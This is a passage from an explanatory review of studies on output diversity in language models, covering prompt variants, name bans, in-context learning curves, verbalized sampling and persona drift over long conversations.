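Three of the nine changes to the plain prompt clearly raised originality. The table shows the averages for these three and for five of the other prompts.

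| Prompt | Originality | Ideas per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.49 | 58 |
| Role: "the most creative person on the planet" | 3.89 | 20 |
| Hints to think across art, survival, science fiction and other fields | 3.88 | 55 |
| Instruction to avoid generic ideas and repeated themes | 3.81 | 24 |
| Different wording | 3.63 | 63 |
| One example | 3.48 | 50 |
| Questions to think through step by step | 3.46 | 61 |
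| Spelling mistakes | 3.48 | 56 |

The plain prompt already asked for "original and creative ideas", so asking for creativity alone does not explain these gains. The reworded prompt also asked for "unusual" uses that go beyond the typical ones, which may explain its small gain.

The 36% figure depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. Without the three prompts that worked, the variance between the prompts' average scores falls to about one-seventh of its size. If the researchers had tested ten paraphrases, they would probably have found that prompts hardly matter, and if they had tested stranger prompts, they might have found that prompts matter more than the model.

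The role prompt also made replies much shorter. OpenAI's GPT 5.1 listed 216 uses on average with the plain prompt and 55 with the role prompt. A list of 216 uses is bound to include some dull ones, so part of the gain may come from dropping them. The hints are better evidence that a prompt can improve the ideas themselves. With hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed more uses (59 instead of 45), yet their average originality rose from 3.50 to 4.01.

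The effect of the role differed greatly between models.

| Model | Plain | Role | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 3.52 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.50 | 4.26 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.30 | 3.84 | 3.66 |
| GPT 5.2 | 3.50 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.39 | 3.51 | 3.65 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.39 | 3.50 | 3.82 |

The role helped the fairly small Gemma far more than the much larger Qwen, so size doesn't explain the differences. Haase and colleagues suggest that a role brings out creative ability only in models that are good at role-play. The hints raised Qwen's score to 3.82, so Qwen could evidently produce more original ideas than it did with the role.

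In the role, Grok's average reply scored 4.39, above the 4.36 a reply needed to be in the top 1% of the whole study. But a good prompt didn't always make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.03 with the plain prompt, higher than seven of the other 11 models scored with any prompt.

These results cover one object, and longer ideas tended to score higher. The ranking of models held up when Haase and colleagues adjusted for length, but a prompt that draws out longer descriptions could still score slightly higher for that reason. Like the AlienBench score, the originality score doesn't show whether a model repeats itself across replies.

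One small formatting rule did reduce variety. When a prompt asked for ideas without titles or colons, the models followed the rule almost perfectly, but the share of ideas that appeared only once fell by 5.9 percentage points. The outputs included more than a hundred exact duplicates of common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse. The researchers think the rule forced the models out of their usual formats and into the same few sentences.

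Instructions can also shift answers to questions that have a right answer. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the same pairs of sentences, with instructions that emphasised either whether the first sentence supports the second or whether it contradicts it. The researchers report measurable changes in the models' judgements. These changes may make the answers better or worse.

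### Does banning a favourite produce variety?

The one-word census showed that models usually answer with mustard if a user rules out ketchup. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested whether a longer list of banned answers works better. They had 20 models write stories in four languages, each including five objects in a fixed order, and recorded the characters' names.

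With a plain prompt, a model gave its most common name to 21% of its named characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the usual top names. In English, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the 100 most popular in the US birth records the researchers used.

They measured concentration as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If a name occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this chance is

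$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The sum has two parts, one from names that were already common with the plain prompt (at least 2% of characters) and one from all other names. A ban that worked perfectly would bring both parts close to zero. A ban that only produced new favourites would lower the first part and raise the second.

The researchers either told the model to avoid clichéd names or listed its 20 most frequent names and banned them.

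| | Plain prompt | "Avoid clichés" | 20 names banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common name | 21% | 23% | 8% |
| Number of different names | 75 | 78 | 154 |
| Chance of a match on a new favourite | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Real names among English characters | 52% | 46% | 20% |

Banning a list of 20 names reduced the chance of a match on an old favourite from 7.0% to 0.2%. Matches on other names rose by 1.2 percentage points, so new favourites made up for a little under a fifth of the drop. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that such lists displace repetition instead of removing it, and compare this to squeezing a balloon. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because the new favourites were much weaker than the old ones.

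Some displacement would happen even if a model just skipped the banned names. If half of all characters had those names before the ban, every other name would become twice as common, and two characters would be four times as likely to share one of the remaining names.

The ban apparently led models to invent names as well as skip the forbidden ones. The share of real names fell by more than half in English and Spanish, and from 43% to 9% in German. Google's Gemma 3 27B replaced Tiber, which it had used 68 times, with Hemlock, which it used 44 times. One version of Qwen replaced Elara with Zog. The models may have invented names because a long list of forbidden ones suggests that the user wants something exotic.

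Adding the list to the prompt can make the results much worse, as it did with Llama 3.3 70B. With the plain prompt, the model gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories. With the list, it did so far more often, and it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times in about 200 stories. The chance of a match rose from 2.8% to 8.1%, although the first figure comes from only about 30 characters.

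The general instruction to avoid clichés had no statistically significant effect, and the concentration of names rose in 13 of the 20 models. A model that writes each story in a separate conversation has no access to the names in the others, so it can't detect that Elara has become a cliché. The instruction didn't reduce the concentration of opening phrases either, which in one case rose from 32.5% to 53.8%.

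This seems to contradict the bottle study, where an instruction to avoid generic ideas worked well, but the two studies differed in their instructions and measures. The bottle study's instruction gave examples of what to avoid, such as "holding water", and told the model to vary its ideas within one list, where the earlier ideas were visible. That study measured originality within each reply, while the other measured repetition across separate stories.

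Supplying five objects in the prompt did more to make whole stories differ than warning against clichés. Among 15 models, the average similarity between stories was 0.312 without the objects, and 0.309 when the prompt without them also warned against clichés. With the objects, it was 0.271. Showing the objects as pictures instead of words made names less concentrated in four of five model families, and reduced the chance of a match by 42% to 90% in three versions of Qwen, but made almost no difference to Gemma.

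### How many examples does it take?

The single example in the bottle study had no measurable effect. It suggested using the bottle to dispense yarn without tangles, which is sensible but not very strange. Even a better example might have done little, because the first few examples of an unlikely behaviour often have almost no visible effect.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this with a formula for the odds of a behaviour. Odds compare the probability $p$ that something happens with the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.001 gives odds of 1 to 999. Taking logarithms lets separate pieces of evidence add up. After $N$ examples of a behaviour,

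$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The prior term $b$ is the log-odds with no examples, and is negative when the model would rarely behave this way. The other term is the evidence from the examples. $\gamma$ sets its overall strength, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value of each additional example declines.

In the example of the trick coin in the previous section, every tail doubled the odds, so seven tails added seven times as much evidence as one. This is the case where $\alpha$ is zero. Earlier studies of long prompts had found that successive examples have less and less effect on a real model. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that example number $n$ adds an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Adding up these amounts gives approximately

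$$\int_0^N A\,n^{-\alpha}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $A/(1-\alpha)$ is the $\gamma$ in the formula. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples give twice as much evidence. If the tails counted this way, it would take 44 of them instead of seven to make the trick coin more likely.

Suppose the odds of a behaviour start at 1 to 999, and $N$ examples add $\sqrt{N}$ to the log-odds. The log-odds start at $-\log 999$, or about $-6.91$, so the odds are even when $\sqrt{N} = 6.91$, which takes about 48 examples.

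| Examples | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | −4.91 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 3.16 | −3.74 | 2.3% |
| 25 | 5 | −1.91 | 13% |
| 48 | 6.93 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 60 | 7.75 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.09 | 96% |

The first ten examples raise the probability of the behaviour by only about two percentage points, although they provide nearly half the evidence needed for even odds. Between 25 and 60 examples, the probability rises by 57 points. The behaviour therefore seems to appear suddenly, even though the evidence builds up smoothly. If the sampler always takes the most probable answer, the output changes completely at the 48th example. Someone who gives up after five examples may have stopped too early.

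To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would make various statements. Each example in the prompt paired such a question with a persona's answer. One persona believed that life has no meaning and another rejected the idea of moral truth, views that an assistant seldom expresses by default. The persona's answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always answering "yes".

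For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula accurately predicted the probability of a matching answer. Across five personas, its predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Similar models from Alibaba and Google gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.97. The formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B well, but that model took on a persona after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more.

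The correlation overstates how much the formula would help someone choose a prompt. The researchers fitted the constants to part of each task's data before predicting the rest, and they fitted averages over many prompts. A user with a new task doesn't know $b$, $\gamma$ or $\alpha$, so they can't use the formula to work out in advance whether they need five examples or 100.

The held-out data came from runs with different strengths of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state. Within a limited range, steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and the evidence from examples adds to that. If steering added 3 in the case above, the odds would be even after about 16 examples instead of 48. Steering too strongly made the answers no better than chance, even after many examples.

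Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task with no persona. The model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples swapped the meanings of the labels, so a sentence about rising profits might be labelled negative. The formula's predictions still had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, but the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. This may be because the model has a stronger prior for a word's ordinary meaning than for an assistant's opinions, or because each swapped label provides weaker evidence.

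These tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the results show that examples can make an unlikely behaviour the usual one, but not that they produce a wide range of rare outputs. A hundred examples of one odd style may just establish a new default, as the Bayesian theory in the previous section suggests.

### What if the right answer is an unlikely one?

The pull toward likely text can also cause mistakes when the prompt allows only one correct answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) showed this with several tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding a message just means moving every letter back by that number, whether or not the message makes sense. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

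*Embers of Autoregression* also reports that outputs far from the correct answer were often famous sayings or quotations. Other wrong answers contained words related to ciphers, apparently because the instructions had mentioned one. The words of an instruction can therefore influence an output in ways the user didn't intend.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from a later model, GPT-4o, which had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", which means nothing. GPT-4o worked through the letters correctly but gave its final answer as "ranker zlmqwe".

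The same odds calculation can explain such a mistake. Suppose the decoded letters favour "rakibo" over "ranker" by 1,000 to 1, but "ranker" is 10,000 times more common in the model's training text. The combined odds then favour "ranker" by ten to one. Clearer evidence from the letters would reverse the result, so careful working usually helps.

Working step by step didn't remove the effect in GPT-4, however. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had it decode shift ciphers this way and still found higher accuracy for likely answers. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, because a larger shift gives more chances for error, but it jumped at a shift of 13, which is common on the internet. A variant of the task that used numbers showed that GPT-4 had the skills to decode the messages almost perfectly.

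OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, did better but had the same weakness. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens on unlikely answers, which suggests they were harder for it. The paper concludes that training a model to reason can reduce this sensitivity to probability but might not remove it.

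The test on o1 appears to be the latest direct one, and reasoning models have improved greatly since 2024. Newer models may decode these ciphers with few errors, but later studies found a related problem when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned:

- *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that reasoning models fall back on familiar methods in mathematics and puzzles, even when they are able to follow the unusual instruction they were given.
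- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) changed a rule in standard problems and found that fine-tuned models tended to ignore the new rule and use the one they had memorised.
- *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gave models premises that conflicted with their stored knowledge. Accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the baseline for the task, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. When a premise merely added something new, accuracy was 60% to 75% before fine-tuning and about 90% after it.

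These studies use unusual rules or premises, whereas the cipher tests require unusual answers. These studies therefore make it plausible that newer models still favour familiar outputs, but they don't measure how often a current model replaces a correct but improbable string with a familiar one.

Reasoning doesn't reliably make open-ended outputs less typical either. In the bottle study, the version of Qwen 3 235B that reasons before answering scored 0.12 points higher for originality than the ordinary version. In the study of names, Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared four models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, two characters were between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points more likely to share a name. A model can check a decoded message letter by letter, but it can't check a story in the same way to find out whether a name such as Elara is overused.

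## Does asking for several answers at once bring back the rare ones?

If a user asks for five stories in one reply instead of in five separate conversations, the earlier stories become part of the text the model continues, so it can make the later ones different. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling, distinguish three kinds of request: one joke about coffee, five jokes, or five jokes with a probability for each.

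### Why the requests have different most likely replies

In the earlier example of four boat names, sharpening cut the probability of the name Tuesday from 5% to 0.08%. That figure applies when the user asks for one name. If the user asks for four, the reply is a list, and sharpening acts on the probabilities of whole lists.

Lists in ordinary text seldom repeat an item, so a list of different names is much more likely than one that gives Kittiwake four times. Suppose the base model gives a 60% probability to a list with all four names and 40% to a list that leaves out Tuesday. Cubing and rescaling these probabilities gives 77% and 23%. Sharpening therefore makes Tuesday more common in lists, although it almost eliminated Tuesday as a single answer.

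If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most likely reply might be the four names with 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% beside them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fully collapsed model should give an even spread of items when asked for a plain list, and something close to the distribution the base model learned when asked for probabilities. Their proof depends on assumptions about how the base model treats such requests, so only experiments can show whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

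### How verbalized sampling works

The standard procedure needs nothing but a prompt, so it also works in a chat app that doesn't let users change the temperature:

1. The prompt asks for a set of answers, usually five, each with a numerical probability.
2. It tells the model to sample the answers at random from the full distribution.
3. The model writes the whole list in one reply.
4. The user keeps all the answers, or a program draws one, either according to the stated probabilities or with equal chances.
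5. If the user needs more answers, the program repeats the call. Thirty answers take six calls.

Longer lists would need fewer calls, but Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when a list gets too long. They also tried a version in which the model reasons before writing the list, and another that asks for five more answers in the same conversation.

To get rarer answers, a user can ask for samples from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. The probabilities of five such answers add up to less than 0.5, so if they are accurate, more than half of the distribution lies outside the list. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds produced more varied poems, stories and jokes. But the probability the model writes beside a joke need not match its probability of producing that joke in a separate call, so the threshold may work mainly as an instruction to be unusual.

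### How much variety did it add?

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. For creative writing, they used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers to each prompt. They compared verbalized sampling with asking directly, asking the model to reason first, asking for a plain list of five answers, and repeatedly asking for another answer in the same conversation.

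Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, measured by the average distance in meaning between answers. One prompt asked for a story that began "Without a goodbye". Three direct requests each produced a story in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses during a dance.

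People also rated pairs of answers for variety, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieved 93% of the improvement, so the probabilities added very little. For stories, the plain list barely helped.

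The gains were larger for more capable models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two pairs of models are weak evidence of a general trend.

Plain lists and standard verbalized sampling both lowered the quality scores from a judge model, but less for the larger models. Versions of verbalized sampling in which the model reasoned first or continued the conversation raised the larger models' scores.

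The extra variety was also useful for training. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method, then fine-tuned three small models on them. The small models' average accuracy was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with questions from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with standard verbalized sampling.

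Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Tulu 3. With direct prompting, the diversity score of its poems fell from 45.4% for the base model to 10.8% after preference training, or 23.8% of the base level. With verbalized sampling, the trained model scored about 30%, or 66.8% of the base level. Some of the base model's variety probably came from incoherent poems, so full recovery isn't necessarily the right goal.

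The measure also favours lists. Suppose a model gives the same five unrelated jokes in every call. Six calls produce 30 jokes, which form 435 pairs. Of these pairs, 75 are identical and 360 are different, so the average distance is 83%, even though more calls would never produce a sixth joke.

Counting the distinct valid answers avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues did this for 40 questions such as "Name a US state", collecting 100 answers to each in lists of 20. Verbalized sampling found more of the valid answers than direct requests or plain lists did, and nearly all of its answers were correct.

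### Are the probabilities necessary?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that simply asking for all the possible answers works about as well as verbalized sampling, and sometimes better. They scored a set of $B$ answers by its diversity coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{total quality of the distinct answers}}{\text{highest total possible with } B \text{ answers}}$$

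If 50 answers include 20 distinct ones, each with a quality of 5 out of 10, the coverage is $100/500$, or 20%. For a question with a short list of right answers, coverage is the share of those answers that the model finds.

Liu and colleagues tried the list request in the user's message and in a system prompt, with and without probabilities. The table gives coverage after 100 answers on simple questions, such as naming a day of the week, and on open-ended prompts from NoveltyBench.

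| Request | Simple, Llama 8B | Simple, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message, plain list | 92.4% | 92.8% | 16.2% | 16.5% |
| User's message, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| System prompt, plain list | 83.0% | 76.3% | 14.9% | 11.1% |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 89.3% | 77.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |

The last row follows the original verbalized sampling prompt most closely, and the plain list in the user's message beats it in every column. But the two prompts differ in the wording and position of the request as well as in whether they ask for probabilities. Within the system prompt, asking for probabilities helped Llama and made little difference to GPT-4o. In the user's message, it lowered coverage in three of the four columns. Asking for probabilities therefore had no consistent effect in these tests, and GPT-4o's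 results depended much more on how the prompt asked for the list.

These prompts asked for every possible answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five. The results therefore don't show that probabilities are useless in short lists, and the human ratings of stories suggest that they help there.

Longer lists have a drawback. Liu and colleagues took a set of real user prompts, chose one of 18 open models at random for each, and collected 50 answers per prompt.

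| Answers requested per call | Distinct answers | Average quality (out of 10) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all the answers at once doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered their quality, and later answers in a list tended to be worse than earlier ones. On the open-ended NoveltyBench prompts, the answers were about a third as long as those to single requests. A user who needs one good answer may be better off asking for just one.

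Newer models give similar results. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that plain lists often produced more variety than any of the earlier methods it tried. It counted only replies whose quality score was above 95% of the average for direct replies to the same prompt, so poor answers couldn't inflate the result.

The paper's own system, Gacha Decoding, calls the model several times and uses an outside random number generator to choose between options. The table compares each simpler method with it by showing how many Gacha Decoding replies were as varied as 256 replies from that method, for Opus 4.8 on open-ended chat prompts.

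| Method | Equivalent number of Gacha replies |
|---|---|
| Plain lists | about 55 |
| A randomly chosen persona in each prompt | about 23 |
| Verbalized sampling | about 12 |
| A random string in each prompt | about 7 |

Geng and colleagues suggest two reasons why plain lists did better here than in earlier work. They tuned the length of the lists, and they collected up to 512 replies per prompt, compared with about 8 to 32 in earlier studies. With only 30 answers, a method that repeats the same few lists can still look varied.

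They also found that variety under earlier methods stagnated or declined as models became more capable. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trend in Zhang and colleagues' results, which concern the gain over direct prompting. That gain can grow even if both the method and direct prompting produce less variety.

Asking for several answers at once doesn't help every model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) measures how well a model's samples match a target distribution. Asking for 10 samples at once raised Nemotron 3 Super 120B's score for sets of 100 samples by 17 points, and the much smaller Ministral 3 3B's by 14. Asking for 35 at once lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score by about 4 points, probably because the model repeated itself.

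The added variety can also be superficial. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, had six models write mathematics problems and comments on student essays. They compared direct requests with verbalized sampling and with a plain request for 20 varied answers. To detect superficial changes, they replaced names, numbers and quotations with neutral labels. They also classified each output by what the student had to do, such as solve an equation or explain someone else's mistake.

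With direct requests, 73% of the models' essay comments called for mechanical corrections, compared with 48% of teachers' comments. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two list methods added variety largely in surface features, such as the numbers in an equation, without widening the range of work students had to do.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model can describe a fair coin by writing "heads 50%, tails 50%" in every call. To simulate flipping one, it has to answer "heads" in about half of its calls and "tails" in the rest, which requires it to give the two answers equal probability. A model can therefore describe the coin correctly and still answer "heads" every time.

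Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference with US states. Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked for states with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states appear in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The KL divergence was 0.12, roughly the gap between a fair coin and one that lands heads 73% of the time. This result describes the probabilities the model wrote, not the states it would name in separate calls.

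In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the gap with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024. Each prompt described a distribution and asked for one draw from it. For five of six types of distribution, the model correctly named the type and its settings at least 90% of the time. But when the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%.

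They measured the error by the total variation distance between the model's distribution $p$ and the target $q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions share no outcomes. If the model answers only heads or tails, the coin's distance is $0.678 - 0.005 = 0.673$. Even a perfect sampler has some error after a finite number of draws, so Arabi and colleagues subtracted the error expected from chance alone.

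Verbalized sampling reduced the median error on 100 harder distributions by only 12%, from 0.589 with direct requests to 0.518. Choosing the best temperature separately for every distribution reduced it by 19%, but that requires knowing the right answer in advance. Larger untrained models did no better than the small one with direct requests.

A program can avoid the model's unreliable draws by asking for the list once and using a random number generator to choose from it. If the list gives Tuesday a probability of 5%, the program will pick it about once in twenty draws. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to simulate how people respond when someone tries to persuade them to donate to charity. At each turn, the model listed several possible replies and a program chose one at random. The simulated donations matched real ones more closely than those from direct prompting, and GPT-4.1 did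 as well as a small model fine-tuned on real conversations.

However, the program can only be as accurate as the list. Qwen's written probabilities were as wrong as its draws, with a median distance of 0.71 from the target. The model could name a distribution but couldn't reliably work out the probability of each outcome. Claude's list of states was much more accurate, although the two tests differ too much to show whether size explains the difference.

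### Can a random string drive the choice?

Another approach is to put randomness into the prompt. In seed prompting, which Geng and colleagues attribute to Misaki and Akiba, a program adds a random string such as "aYn67" and an instruction for the model to base its answer on that string. Each call then has a different prompt, so the answers can differ even if the sampler always takes the most probable token.

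A model can also write the string itself and calculate its choice from it. This can work even when the model is bad at choosing digits at random. Suppose each digit it writes is odd 60% of the time, independently of the others. It adds up $n$ digits and answers "heads" if the sum is even. The probability of heads is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 2 \times 0.6)^n$$

The probability is 40% with one digit, 52% with two, and 49.98% with five, because the biases largely cancel out. But if the model writes the same five digits in every call, it will give the same answer each time. A string from an outside program doesn't have this problem, though the model still has to do the arithmetic correctly.

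A random string is less useful for open-ended writing, because there is no obvious way to calculate a plot from "aYn67". This may be why random strings came last in the comparison on Opus 4.8, behind random personas, which suggest a subject or a point of view. Strings haven't solved the problem of drawing from a distribution either. Arabi and colleagues tried a related method on Qwen, and it did no better than tuning the temperature, which gave a 19% reduction.

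### Does this disprove the claim that prompting can't fix collapse?

Verbalized sampling nearly tripled the diversity of a post-trained model's poems without changing its weights. This seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse in diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining, but the two studies tested different things.

| | Karouzos and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
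|---|---|---|
| Model | Olmo 3 7B | Tulu 3 70B |
| Change made without retraining | Suppressing the model's reasoning | Asking for five answers with probabilities |
| Answers compared | 16 separate replies to the same prompt | 30 poems from lists of five |
| Effect on diversity | Almost none | From 10.8% to about 30% |

The measurements are compatible because a model can have a narrow distribution for "write a poem" and still write a varied list when the prompt asks for five. But the list results show that Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion is too broad.

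A fairer test would ask the models that Karouzos and colleagues studied for lists. *UnpredictaBench* comes close, since it includes an Olmo 3 model of the same size. That model's samples matched the targets better when it was asked for lists of 10 or 35 answers, at every sample size. But the benchmark's tasks involve drawing from known distributions, so they don't show whether lists would also restore the variety of Olmo's stories.

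The narrower claim, that a prompt can't fully undo the effect of training, is still plausible. Even with verbalized sampling, Tulu's poems scored about a third lower on diversity than the base model's, and some of the missing poems may have been good. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) supports this possibility. With the same verbalized sampling prompt, models gave more varied correct answers after the researchers restored some of their layers to their state before post-training.

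## Does a prompted departure last through a long conversation?

A prompt that changes a model's first reply may have little effect on its twentieth. For example, a model told to play a grumpy pirate may gradually turn back into a polite assistant. Researchers call this persona drift, but they also use the term when a model with no assigned role starts as a polite assistant and turns into something else as the conversation goes on.

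### How an assigned role fades

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They proposed that this happened because the models paid less and less attention to the system prompt. Attention weights add up to 1, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the text grows. If every token got equal attention, a 200-token system prompt would get half of the attention after 200 tokens of conversation and 5% after 3,800.

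Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the remaining tokens split the other 80% in the same proportions as before. Only someone who runs the model can do this, so anyone else has to repeat the instruction.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared ways of repeating the prompt during a conversation. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated those turns on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

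In four versions, a program reminded the model of its role by sending either the full description again or two sentences telling it to remember its persona. The program sent the reminder either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. In a fifth version, a separate model compared the 18 ratings with their starting values and wrote a short instruction about whatever had changed.

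| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

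None of the reminders stopped the drift. The 87% figure also excludes the early turns, when scores fell steeply before the first reminder. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 19.9 points without reminders and by 7.7 points with specific instructions, about 61% less.

Waiting for the score to move before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and it didn't reduce the number of reminders. The two-sentence version was typically sent five times, the most the design allowed.

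The specific instructions worked best, but they targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges were scoring. A model told to sound more distracted will probably score higher on distraction, whether or not the student is more convincing overall.

Dongre and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and in a benchmark of realistic multi-turn conversations, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Drift levels off if something in the conversation keeps correcting it. For example, if each turn adds two points of drift and removes a fifth of the accumulated total, the total settles at ten, because a fifth of ten is two. If each turn removed two-fifths instead, the total would settle at five.

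The simulated students were still drifting at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that requests in a task-based conversation may keep bringing up the goal, whereas the friend's questions didn't restate the student's persona.

### What happens if the role leaves the system prompt?

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a case in which an agent suddenly lost its role. The always-on agent, called Paul and built on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also denied that it could message its user on Discord, the chat service they were using.

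A fault in the software around the model caused this. The software put Paul's description in the system prompt when it started a session but left it out when it resumed one. The conversation history still contained the model's earlier replies as Paul.

Fraile Navarro tried to reproduce the fault in 40 sessions. In each, the agent received between one and 15 "heartbeats" (automated messages that keep it checking for work) before a person wrote to it. It went wrong in 37 sessions, for example by treating Paul as a third party or failing to recognise that a person was addressing it. It made no such errors in 20 sessions where the software sent Paul's description on every turn.

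The number of heartbeats made little difference. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, so the loss wasn't gradual. Another 20 sessions replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation rich in detail about Paul, and the agent never treated Paul as someone else. Restoring the description also brought Paul back in all 25 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

A user may not notice that the role has gone. Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user contradicted them, but when asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of these 18 agents answered primarily as Paul. Most of the others said they were Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered primarily as Paul.

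This looks like a return to the trained default, but the system prompt still contained more than 27,000 characters of the underlying program's instructions, which may have favoured the name Claude. The experiments also cover only one model.

The simulated students' behaviour faded even though their description stayed in the system prompt throughout. A system prompt may therefore be much better at maintaining a character's name than a way of speaking. The model needs only one fact to answer as Paul, but sounding like a distracted student takes many small choices in every reply, and the model can slip back into its usual style at any of them.

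### How do researchers locate the default assistant?

To study drift in models with no assigned role, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked at activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and worked in four steps:

1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost.
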